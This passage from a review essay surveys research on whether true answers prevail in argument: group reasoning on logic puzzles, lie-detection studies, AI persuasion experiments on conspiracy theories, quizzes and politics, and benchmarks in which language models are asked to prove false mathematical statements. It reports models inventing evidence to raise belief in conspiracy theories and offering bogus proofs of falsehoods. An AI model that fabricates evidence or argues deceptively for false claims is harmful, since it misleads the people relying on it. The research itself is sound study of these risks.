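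Across all these tests, arguments for the right answer changed 145 of 339 wrong answers (43%), and arguments for the wrong answer changed one of 105 right answers (1%). The results of Carro and colleagues' consultancies on science and technology differed mainly in how often people gave up a right answer. A single advocate corrected about the same share of mistaken judges, but misled 44% of those who had been right.

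The comparison is not quite fair to the consultancies, because people who had solved a puzzle usually understood why its tempting answer was wrong. In most of the tests, Trouche and colleagues excluded anyone who was right for a bad reason. A judge with a correct but vague opinion about nuclear fusion is less equipped to resist a false argument. The false arguments about the puzzles also came from people who believed the tempting answer themselves, and a skilled advocate might have written better ones.

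People who were more confident in their wrong answers to the puzzle about Linda were no less likely to change their minds. Of those who were initially wrong, 42% of the more confident half changed their minds, compared with 36% of the less confident half.

Face-to-face groups gave similar results. Of 22 groups of students, 11 had at least one member who had already solved the puzzle about Linda, and all 11 adopted the right answer. In five of them, one member had convinced all the others, who had agreed on the wrong answer. Three more groups found the answer although every member had started out wrong, and eight never found it. But some students agreed with the right answer without understanding it. Only 31 of the 55 students in the successful groups could then solve two similar puzzles alone.

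Confidence played a larger role in other research. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematics problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right gave the right answer, but seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong gave the wrong one. One explanation is that some people with the right answer had guessed it and could not defend it. Another, from a 2013 study by Aramovich and Larson, is that people who are alone in having the right answer may keep quiet if they are unsure of it. A debate avoids the second problem by assigning someone to speak for each answer.

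Trouche and colleagues found an exception among 10-year-olds. On two arithmetic puzzles, 14 of the 15 groups with a correct member adopted the right answer, but on a third only eight of 13 did. The researchers had adapted the third from a puzzle about a man who buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it again for $90. He makes $20, but people often say $10 because they subtract a $10 "loss" for buying the horse back at a higher price. The children with the right answer had added up the payments correctly, but may have found it hard to contradict a confident classmate. To refute the wrong answer, they had to explain why the loss should not be counted, not just repeat their own sum.

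### How a right answer spreads

In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) gave the bat-and-ball and Linda puzzles to 12 groups averaging 19 students. In six groups, students could talk to their neighbours. In the other six, they could only show their neighbours their written answers. The right answer spread quickly in the talking groups, even where only two of 14 or three of 24 students had started with it. Seeing other people's answers without discussion did not speed up improvement. In one talking group, nobody had the right answer when the discussion began, and the group never found it.

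In a separate online test, Claidière and colleagues told people who had the wrong answer only that 45 of 50 earlier participants had chosen the right one, and none of them switched. AI models may be more easily swayed, since repetition alone worked on those that Tan and colleagues tested.

The experimenters' authority persuaded some people, but it was much less effective secondhand. When the experimenters announced the right answer, 39% of those who had been wrong accepted it, or 78% if the experimenters also gave an argument. When people instead read another participant's report that the experimenters had given that answer, only four of 28 switched. Arguments, however, stayed equally persuasive along chains of eight people, each of whom read an argument by someone the previous argument had convinced. People seemed to rebuild an argument once they understood it. Of 26 who were convinced by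 an incomplete one, 18 wrote a complete version of their own.

Claidière and colleagues also simulated a population in which 10% of each generation solves the problem alone. Everyone else hears *N* arguments from the previous generation and, if at least one is correct, accepts it and can repeat it with probability *t*. The share *p* of people with the right answer settles at the value where *p* = 0.1 + 0.9*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*). If *t* is 0.5, that share is about 18% when people hear one argument and 49% when they hear three. In the simulation, nobody abandons a right answer after hearing a wrong argument. This is nearly true of these puzzles but was far from true in the science and technology consultancies.

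### Sincere people and short problems

Almost everyone in these experiments was trying to find the right answer. According to *Reasoning and Argumentation*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, discussion helps most when people disagree but share the same incentives. Debaters rewarded for winning don't share the same incentives. The business scholar Nate Meikle points out in *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022), a University of Kansas article, that colleagues don't always share them either. An employee may want the right answer but want to please the boss more. Moshman notes in a later review that groups can be less rational than their members.

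The puzzles were also short enough to explain in a sentence or two, but a longer problem is not necessarily harder to argue about. Suppose ten people whose marital status is unknown stand in a line between Paul, who is married, and Patrick, who is not. Each person is looking at the next, and the question is whether any married person is looking at an unmarried one. There are 1,024 possible combinations, but because the line starts with a married person and ends with an unmarried one, a married person must be looking at an unmarried one somewhere along it. A group can settle the question at once if one member sees this, but has a lot of checking to do if nobody does.

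None of these group experiments used conclusions that people already believed for other reasons. With such conclusions, belief bias could leave a group with nobody to object to a bad argument. In the first experiment by Evans and colleagues, only 8% of students rejected the invalid argument with a believable conclusion. At that rate, a random group of five would have about a 34% chance of including someone who rejected it. In the second experiment the rejection rate was 34%, which would raise that chance to 87%. Groups whose members share the same beliefs would probably do worse than random groups.

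## Experiments on detecting lies

Research on lie detection deals with speakers who know that what they are saying is false, whereas the people who argued over logic puzzles were nearly all sincere. In the standard experiment, people talk about an opinion, an event they saw or their part in a staged crime, and the researcher tells them when to lie. Judges then call each statement a truth or a lie. Half the statements are lies, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

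*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people judged 16 statements of just under a minute each. On average, judges were right 54% of the time. They believed 61% of the truths and 53% of the lies, so the truth advantage was about 8 percentage points, compared with 68 in the debates between people about hidden stories.

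Seeing the speaker hardly helped judges detect lies. They were right 50.5% of the time with silent video, 53% with sound alone and 54% with both. In direct comparisons, people who read a transcript did about as well as people who heard the speaker, so most of the useful information was probably in the words.

In 20 comparisons, police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors and other presumed experts were about as accurate as people without their experience who judged the same statements. In *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (Hartwig, 2005), 30 police officers with an average of almost 22 years' service questioned a mock suspect however they liked. They were right 56.7% of the time, and did exactly as well when they watched a colleague's interview on video. One explanation is that the job provides little feedback. A customs officer, for example, never learns which of the travellers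 he waved through were smugglers.

### Trust and its limits

People asked to detect lies believe lies more often than they disbelieve truths. The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains this with truth-default theory, which holds that people presume honesty unless something makes them suspicious. This presumption makes communication efficient and is usually correct, because most of what people say is honest, but it also means they sometimes believe lies.

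The experiments hide this benefit because they use equal numbers of truths and lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) addresses this issue in a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data. If 90% of statements were true, judges with the average rates above would be right about 60% of the time, while someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time.

One objection is that the standard experiment is a poor test of the theory. Participants know that some speakers are lying, which should suspend a presumption of honesty, and they do call about 44% of statements lies. Some psychologists also think the bias comes from uncertainty. They argue that people who can't find a useful clue rely on what they know about the situation, and would lean towards disbelief where they expected lies.

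Bond and DePaulo's own explanation is that people picture a liar as anxious and ashamed, but most liars find their own lies easy to excuse and don't look that way. Calling someone a liar is also a serious accusation. Consistent with this, judges who were talking to the speaker believed about 65% of statements, more than onlookers did, but were no more accurate.

None of these accounts explains why accuracy is so low. Across the studies, the share of statements that judges believed was almost uncorrelated with the share they got right (r = −.008). *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tested two other explanations, that people rely on the wrong cues and that valid cues are scarce. If valid cues are scarce, teaching people to watch more closely will achieve little, and an interviewer has to make liars and honest people behave differently.

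### Withholding the evidence

Most experiments also exclude the evidence that exposes lies in everyday life. In research cited by Bond and DePaulo, people who described how they had discovered a lie rarely mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. They had usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or other people.

The strategic use of evidence brings such information into a police interview. The interviewer first picks out the facts in the case file that point to the suspect, such as a sighting of the suspect's car near the crime. The interviewer then asks an open question to get the suspect's own account, without mentioning the car. Next come questions about whether the suspect has a car, what it looks like, whether they used it that day and where they drove. The interviewer reveals the sighting only at the end. An innocent suspect has little reason to hide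 the journey, but a guilty one may leave it out or deny it.

Hartwig first varied only when the interviewer revealed the evidence. Guilty suspects stole money from a briefcase in a shop, while innocent ones visited the same shop for a task that required touching the briefcase. A witness report and fingerprints therefore pointed equally to both groups. Students who watched the recorded interviews were right 62% of the time when the evidence came at the end, and 43% when it came at the start. Suspects who heard the evidence first could fit their stories to it, whether or not they were guilty.

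The full technique did much better in an experiment that Hartwig and three colleagues published in 2006. Each of 82 police trainees interviewed one mock suspect, half of them after about three hours of training in the technique. The trained group was right in 35 of 41 cases (85.4%) and the untrained group in 23 of 41 (56.1%). Trained interviewers believed 85% of the innocent suspects and 14% of the guilty ones, compared with 57% and 45% for untrained interviewers, so the truth advantage rose from 12 points to 71. Even so, 42% of the guilty suspects who faced a trained interviewer thought they had been convincing.

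Later results were less striking. American law enforcement officers trained in the technique were 65% accurate, compared with 43% for untrained officers. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more often when the interviewer reveals it late or gradually. It also found signs that small studies had exaggerated some of the effects.

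Comparing a story with outside evidence detects lies far better than looking for contradictions within the story. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, which combines 52 studies, reports that liars were less consistent with the evidence than honest people were, by 1.38 standard deviations. When people told their story more than once, however, liars were about as consistent from one telling to the next as honest people were.

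### Details that an investigator could check

Interviewers often have no evidence to withhold. In 2014 the psychologists Nahari, Vrij and Fisher introduced the verifiability approach, which instead uses the liar's fear of being checked. Liars want to give enough detail to sound honest, but any detail could expose them, so they may prefer details that nobody can confirm. For a liar, "I watched the ducks on the pond" is safer than "I had coffee with Anna and paid by card."

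A coder marks each detail about what the person saw, heard or did, and about where and when it happened. The coder then counts a detail as verifiable if it involves an identifiable person or if a document, card payment or camera might have recorded it. Nobody has to check the details. The coder takes a willingness to be checked as a sign of honesty, much as the careful judge in a disclosure game takes silence as a sign of bad news. Interviewers also warn people that their statements may be checked, which encourages honest people to include more details that can be confirmed.

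In the original experiment with this warning, honest people gave an average of 17.9 verifiable details and liars 7.0, a difference of 1.14 standard deviations. Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021), in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, repeated it with 72 people, 34 of whom had stolen an exam paper and claimed to have been going about their normal business on campus. Honest people again gave more verifiable details, but the difference was less than half as large, at 0.49 standard deviations. Counting all details, verifiable or not, separated the groups better (0.80).

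Each of the 13 earlier published reports on the method had at least one of its inventors as an author, which is a reason to give the independent result extra weight. But the honest participants in that study had only 15 minutes on campus, compared with 30 in the original, so they may have done fewer things that anyone could confirm.

Practitioners told Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021) that counting details is also impractical during an interview (*The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*). In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) had people rate how detailed a statement was and ignore everything else. In two of their nine studies, 338 people read alibis from students who had either stolen an exam or spent the time normally. Judges free to use any method rated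 true and false alibis almost the same, while those who rated only detail, or only verifiability, gave the true ones much higher scores. When converted into verdicts, these scores were 65% to 70% accurate, compared with 50% to 52% for the unguided judges.

The rule also worked in live interviews. Four interviewers rated 44 people's accounts from 0 to 10 and classed those scoring 6 or more as truthful. They were right about 91% of the honest people and 67% of the liars. The study had no unguided interviewers for comparison, so on its own it doesn't show how much the rule helped.

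Verschuere and colleagues then compared judges who used detail alone with judges who also considered three other cues. In the last study, judges using detail alone were right 66.4% of the time, and those using all four cues 59.1%. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 people and found a smaller gap, 67% against 64.2%. When judges had no fixed rule for turning their detail ratings into verdicts, the single cue did no better than the four (62.4% against 64.2%), which failed to replicate an earlier study in the series. A clear cut-off may therefore matter more than ignoring the other cues.

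The table shows the main cues on one scale. The last column gives the chance that a cue would correctly identify the liar in a pair of one liar and one honest person, assuming that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

| Cue | Difference (standard deviations) | Chance of picking the liar |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency between a person's own statements | 0.05 | 51% |
| Typical behavioural cue (median of 88) | 0.10 | 53% |
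| Contradictions within a statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| Verifiable details, independent replication | 0.49 | 64% |
| Total details, earlier meta-analysis | 0.55 | 65% |
| Verifiable details, original experiment | 1.14 | 79% |
| Consistency with outside evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

Detail may be a weaker cue outside the laboratory. The liars in these studies were told to lie about recent events, and Verschuere and colleagues expect people with more at stake to try harder, for instance by adding details. Liars can now also use a language model to add them.

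AI can also help people judge whether someone is lying, if they follow its predictions. PsyPost's *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* describes an experiment in which an AI model alone was right 90% of the time, but people who saw its predictions and made the final decision were right only 76% of the time. They were especially likely to depart from confident predictions that someone was lying, so people apparently remain reluctant to call someone a liar even when AI predicts a lie. With a weaker model that was right 54% of the time, people were right 57% of the time.

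### Liars and advocates

Hartwig treats deception as a deliberate attempt to make someone believe what the speaker considers untrue. By this definition, a witness who misremembers is not lying, and an advocate for a false conclusion may not be either. Liars in these experiments misreport something they know at first hand, such as where they went that morning. Someone who argues that educated medieval Europeans thought the Earth was flat relies on documents that anyone can read, and may be sincere.

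Demeanour should be no more useful for judging advocates than for detecting liars, since a sincere advocate isn't hiding anything. AI judges had similar trouble assessing consultants that chose their own answers.

Counting details probably doesn't help detect arguments for false conclusions the way it helps detect lies. The case for the flat Earth is full of names, dates and quotations that a reader can look up, and a coder using the verifiability approach would give it a high score. Liars have to invent details or avoid them, but an advocate who selects evidence has plenty of real ones.

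Of these findings, the value of comparing statements with independent evidence is the most likely to hold outside lie-detection experiments. It fits the success of verified quotations in debate, and making such comparisons is one purpose of cross-examination in court. But they expose only false statements, so they don't catch an advocate who misleads by selecting true evidence. The strategic use of evidence also depends on the suspect not knowing what the interviewer knows. In a dispute over public evidence, the advocate has seen the same evidence as everyone else. That is closer to the interviews where suspects heard the evidence at the start and observers were right only 43% of the time.

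Evidence that appears after an advocate has taken a position can restore the interviewer's advantage. A forger cannot make a document agree with letters that nobody has found yet, and a researcher who invents a trial result cannot know what the next trial will show. If such evidence is what matters, false factual claims in law, medicine and history should be vulnerable where independent records or new results keep appearing, and last where the only evidence is one person's word.

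## Persuasion experiments on open-ended questions

For many open-ended questions, evidence that could expose a false answer will not exist for years, and for some it never will. By contrast, card payments, letters or camera footage can expose a lie about where someone was last Tuesday. "False" also means different things for forecasts, policy questions and value questions.

A forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known. "It will rain in Phoenix on Friday" turns out true or false on Friday. A probability is harder to prove wrong, because a dry Friday does not refute someone who put the chance of rain at 70%. But if it rains on only 40 of the 100 days for which a forecaster said 70%, those probabilities were too high.

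A policy question involves both facts and disagreement about how much each fact matters. If a city is considering a charge for driving into the centre, an advocate can be wrong about whether the charge would reduce traffic. But two people who agree that it would cut traffic by a tenth and cost some low-paid drivers £500 a year may still disagree about whether to introduce it.

Some questions are about value, such as whether it is wrong to break a promise to a friend in order to help a stranger. Moral realists hold that answers to these questions are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them. On that view, an advocate can persuade a judge of a moral falsehood, although there is no agreed way to prove that this has happened. Other philosophers deny that there are such moral facts. They think we can ask only whether a person's judgements fit together, or whether people would agree after enough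 discussion.

On either view, argument can expose some mistakes. Someone might say that deterring crime is the only justification for punishment, and then defend punishing a person in secret, which deters nobody else. A critic can show that these positions conflict, but the advocate can resolve the conflict by giving up either one and, if the realists are right, may give up the true one.

### Conspiracy theories

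Conspiracy theories are useful for comparing true and false positions on political subjects, because people dispute them in public but most have a factual answer. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds over about eight minutes. In two experiments, belief in the theory, rated from 0 to 100, fell by 16.8 and 12.3 points more than in control groups that talked with the model about something else. In the first experiment, the effect had not faded two months later.

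Those figures predate a correction. In 2026 the journal *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which warned readers that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that the study's public dataset contained stray rows. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released that September cover 748 and 1,346 people and still show a fall in belief of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had also reproduced the results in two experiments.

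The model argued only against the theories, so the study could not show whether it would have been equally good at promoting them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested both directions. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so the model arguing against a theory was nearly always on the true side.

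The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100. The last column uses the same subtraction as truth advantage, but applies it to belief instead of verdicts.

| Model | False claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief after arguments for | Fall in belief after arguments against | Fall minus rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 27% | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 |
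| GPT-4o, standard | 23% | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 6% | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 |
| Grok 4 | 82% | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 16.1 | 25.3 | 9.2 |

When models were free to lie, the true side had no consistent advantage. People started near the middle of the scale, so belief had about as much room to rise as to fall. The result agrees with the single-advocate debates about COVID-19 claims, where a consultant helped a false answer about as much as a true one. One person went from 49% to 99% sure that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour after talking with GPT-4o, which invented evidence.

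Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims weakened its case for the theories by about two-thirds and hardly affected its case against them. This was partly because the model sometimes argued against a theory it had been told to promote. It did not really try to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When Costello and colleagues compared only conversations in which the model would have followed either instruction, the true side's advantage shrank to about 3 points (p = .045). GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and lowered belief by 14 points.

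The false side did not need false statements to succeed. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguments for a theory still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, through selective use of evidence. Gemini made the largest share of false claims and raised belief less than Claude or Grok did, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

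In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The averages don't show this difference. Costello and colleagues suggest that arguing for a false theory convinced many people that it might have some truth to it, while arguing against one led fewer people to abandon it altogether.

A prompt correction reversed the damage. The researchers told people that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. It is unclear how much of this drop came from the rebuttal and how much from learning that the model had been dishonest, which people may never be told outside an experiment.

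People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theory reduced the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by at most 9 points with any model, and no increase was statistically significant.

### Quiz answers and forecasts

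Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used questions with two possible answers, which made it possible to properly measure a truth advantage. They recruited 1,242 people. Of the 888 who took a quiz, 180 worked alone and the rest chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned a bonus.

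On the factual questions, people chose the right answer 94% of the time when Claude argued for it and the wrong answer 40% of the time when Claude argued for that, a truth advantage of 54 percentage points. For human persuaders, the rates were 90% and 28%, an advantage of 62 points. One human persuader falsely insisted that Darwin had sailed on the *Terrier* and claimed to have read all his letters to the captain.

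Most of this advantage came from what people already knew. The published gains imply that people working alone answered correctly about 80% of the time, so they already preferred right answers to wrong ones by about 60 percentage points. Claude's arguments slightly narrowed that gap.

Accuracy started high, which left little room for improvement, so it also helps to compare the shares of wrong and right answers that changed. When Claude told the truth, it corrected about 14 of every 20 answers that would have been wrong (70%). When it lied, it spoiled about 20 of every 80 that would have been right (25%). Mistaken people were easier to persuade, probably because many of them were guessing. But 25% is still far more than the 1% for the logic puzzles, whose solvers had a proof to rely on.

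Quiz takers became warier of Claude as the quiz went on. Its success rate when arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success rate when arguing for right answers did not fall significantly. People who had confidently rejected one of its false answers were less likely to follow it afterwards. They could reject false answers because they already knew some of the correct ones, which they would not on a subject where every claim was new to them.

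The quiz also included forecasts for two weeks ahead, such as whether petrol would be cheaper in California. The persuaders did not know the answers either, so Liu and colleagues counted an argument as truthful if it followed the trend of the previous two weeks. The overall averages imply that people chose the trend's answer roughly 78% of the time when Claude argued for it, and the opposite answer roughly 57% of the time when Claude argued for that. This gap of about 21 points is much smaller than the gap on the factual questions, which suggests that people had little knowledge to help them resist either argument. The gap does not show an advantage for truth, because a trend can reverse.

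Well-informed people can still disagree about a forecast after long discussion. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group, made up of experts in the field, gave a median probability of 20%. The sceptics, mainly "superforecasters" with an excellent record on short-term questions, gave 0.12%. The groups exchanged arguments at length, but neither moved substantially towards the other.

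The participants also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that might reduce their disagreement. Learning the answer to one of the best they found would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The two groups were closer on the broader question of whether AI would seriously harm humanity within the next thousand years, which the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. Their failure to agree shows that people can still disagree widely after hearing good arguments when no one can yet check the answer. It does not show that anyone argued dishonestly or that either side was right, since the participants, unlike assigned debaters, were defending their own opinions.

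### Political issues

Politics is harder to score because most positions have no official answer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured how much 19 AI models changed people's opinions on 707 political issues, in experiments with 76,977 people. The researchers also counted the factual claims in each conversation and scored their accuracy. They assigned the models' instructions at random, so they could compare instructions that produced many claims with those that produced few.

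Models were more persuasive when they gave more information. Special training made them up to 51% more persuasive and better instructions up to 27%, but the changes that increased persuasion also tended to make the claims less accurate. A model that tries to supply as many facts as possible may run out of accurate ones, so this result does not mean that false claims persuade better than true ones.

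The evidence on conspiracy theories also suggests that persuasion depends mainly on information. *Just the Facts* (2026) links larger falls in conspiracy belief to factual argument, not to rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. However, an appeal to values may not make a conversation less persuasive. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. Conversations that tailored either information or values to the person reduced confidence in the claims, with no significant difference between the two. Both versions included fact-checking, so the comparison does not show what an appeal to values would achieve alone.

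*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A plausible reason is that software can reward a model during training for a correct proof or a working program, but someone has to decide what counts as good policy advice. The political experiments suggest that if developers reward models for changing people's opinions instead, the models may become more persuasive and less accurate.

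The size of the gap is hard to establish because there is no agreed measure of progress on open-ended tasks, and some of the gap may reflect which tasks researchers can score. A model that gives poor policy advice may still be very persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 changed people's beliefs about conspiracy theories by around 20 points in whichever direction the researchers chose.

### Moral and opinion questions

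When a question has no correct answer, researchers can test whether an advocate does better when it argues for its own view. In the 2025 debates run by Carro and colleagues, the models did better when they defended their own views. The researchers had identified those views by asking 300 questions several times and in different words, then keeping the 145 that every model answered consistently. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

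Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may resemble lying, which takes people more effort and can produce more elaborate stories. They also note that the judge's own opinions probably affected its choices. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question in 78% of consultancies and about 85% of debates, whichever model was arguing. Almost everyone would give the same answer to some of the questions, such as whether a judge should take a bribe to free a guilty defendant.

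If the judge shared most of the debaters' opinions, a model defending its own view was usually defending the judge's view too. The better arguments could then have lost because they supported the position the judge already rejected. Testing this would require questions on which the debaters and the judge disagree. Without such a test, the result is weak evidence that sincerity itself makes a model more persuasive.

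The models also adjusted their positions to their audience. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues described the judge to the models as someone likely to disagree with them, such as a vindictive person who favours vigilante justice. The models often chose to defend the judge's likely opinion instead of their own. Without such a description, they rarely chose to argue against their own opinion. On a question of value, two advocates who both want to win may therefore prefer the same side.

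When debaters took turns, the judge also favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing, even after the models swapped places. If the questions had correct answers, this would be a sign under Kovařík and Carey's test that the debates were a poor guide to them.

Human judges have trouble agreeing on who won such debates. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) examined 51 debates on topics such as whether cats are better than dogs and whether cannabis should be legal. Five professional annotators judged who won and assessed features of the arguments, such as whether the reasons were relevant and whether anyone had answered the objections. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.86 on these features but only 0.41 on the winner. They called 24% of the debates draws, while the four AI models judging the same transcripts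 almost never called a draw.

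## Mathematics: flawed proofs and machine checking

Mathematicians nearly always agree eventually on whether a proof works, but this can take years. In 1879 the English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Other mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the mistake.

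### Kempe's mistake

Kempe knew that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. He removed that region, assumed that four colours were enough for the smaller map, and put the region back. If its neighbours used only three colours, he could give it the fourth. If they used all four, he had to recolour part of the map to free one for the region.

The proof correctly handles the case of four neighbours coloured red, green, blue and yellow in order around the region. The regions you can reach from the red neighbour by passing only through red and blue ones form a chain. If this chain doesn't include the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue throughout it turns the red neighbour blue without creating a clash, which frees red for the region. If the chain does include the blue neighbour, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. No green-yellow chain can cross it, so swapping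 green and yellow on one side of it frees green.

The mistake comes with five neighbours, coloured, say, green, red, blue, yellow and red in that order. In the hardest case, a green-blue chain joins the green neighbour to the blue one, and a green-yellow chain joins the green neighbour to the yellow one. The first chain separates one red neighbour from the yellow one, so Kempe could turn that red neighbour yellow. The second separates the other red neighbour from the blue one, so he could turn that one blue. Red would then be free.

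Each swap is safe by itself, but the two walls can cross at a green region. The first swap may then turn part of the second wall from yellow to red. This breaks the wall, so the second swap can spread to the blue neighbour and turn it red, and red is then not free. In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which this happens.

Heawood's map refuted a step in Kempe's proof, but the theorem is true. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for every map, including Heawood's, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. A bad proof of a true theorem can be harder to catch than a bad proof of a false statement, because no example will ever contradict the conclusion. Belief bias also makes the gap harder to find, since readers who rightly expect the theorem to be true have less reason to look for one.

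### A counterexample without an error

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described mistakes of his own in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014). In the early 1990s he and Mikhail Kapranov published a proof of a false result. Carlos Simpson produced a counterexample in 1998 but could not say which step of their proof was wrong. Either the proof or the counterexample had to contain a mistake, and Voevodsky went on believing the proof until 2013.

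Simpson was right, but one of the two people who knew the proof best remained unconvinced for fifteen years. The theory of obfuscated arguments predicts cases like this.

Voevodsky's other mistake was in a lemma in a 1993 paper. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and built on it without noticing the error, which he found himself about six years later. The lemma was false as stated, but a weaker version was enough for everything that depended on it. He said the error went unnoticed because mathematicians seldom check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

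Kempe's proof, by contrast, was short and well known. His case suggests that the number of people who read a proof matters less than the number who look for an error in each step.

### Experts who disagree about a short proof

Experts also disagree about proofs that fit on a single page. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students as they checked short arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about whether some of the arguments were valid, even though they moved back and forth between consecutive lines more than the students did, apparently to work out why each line followed from the one before.

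Inglis, Alcock, Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos then gave 109 research mathematicians an argument from undergraduate calculus (*On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, 2013). The argument derived the integral of 1/*x*, the logarithm, from the integrals of other powers of *x* by letting the power approach −1. About a quarter of the mathematicians called it a valid proof. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians were.

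The researchers showed the mathematicians who had accepted the argument a reason others had given for rejecting it, and most did not change their minds. In the logic puzzles, by contrast, one good argument often converted people at once. A likely reason for the difference is that the mathematicians disagreed about how much a proof may leave to the reader, rather than about a fact. Mathematics has no written rule on that. The argument's conclusion is true, and although it exchanges a limit and an integral without justification, a competent reader could fill that gap.

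In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (2009), Inglis and Mejía-Ramos found that both researchers and students could find an argument more persuasive when it carried an eminent mathematician's name, though apparently only when the argument itself left some doubt. Someone defending a false theorem therefore does best with a step that looks routine but takes work to check.

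### AI models asked to prove false statements

Language models can now produce arguments of this kind in large numbers. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, asked ten models to prove 504 false statements. They took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions, had an AI model turn each one into a plausible but false statement, and had a former Olympiad medallist check the results. One original problem was to find every function that satisfies a certain equation, and the only solution is the function that is always zero. In the altered version, the models had to prove that some other function also satisfies it.

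GPT-5, the best of the ten, offered a proof of the false statement 29% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1, the worst, did so 70% of the time. Some models did better when they could solve the original problem. On problems that call for a proof, GPT-5 "proved" 22% of the false versions when it could solve the original and 48% when it could not. For gpt-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, the figures were 42% and 43%, so being able to solve the original made almost no difference.

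BrokenArXiv, a harder test from 2026, uses research mathematics. Its designers altered 87 results from the abstracts of new papers, for example by reversing an implication (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). A model passes by answering that the altered statement is false or that it cannot prove it. The table gives the newest published scores, from May 2026, beside the same models' scores on research questions with a definite answer.

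| Model | Research questions solved | False statements it declined to prove |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 5% |

The models differ far more in the last column than in mathematical skill. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost the same share of questions, but GPT-5.4 declined more than twice as many false statements. Stronger models have come out since, including GPT-6 Astra, so the scores probably no longer show how well the best available models do.

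Both tests measure how often a model argues for a falsehood when a user asks it to, not whether anyone would believe the argument. In each, an AI judge was told that the statement was false and only had to decide whether the model had tried to prove it. That is an easy task, and on BrokenMath the judge agreed with human labels 95% of the time.

### AI graders

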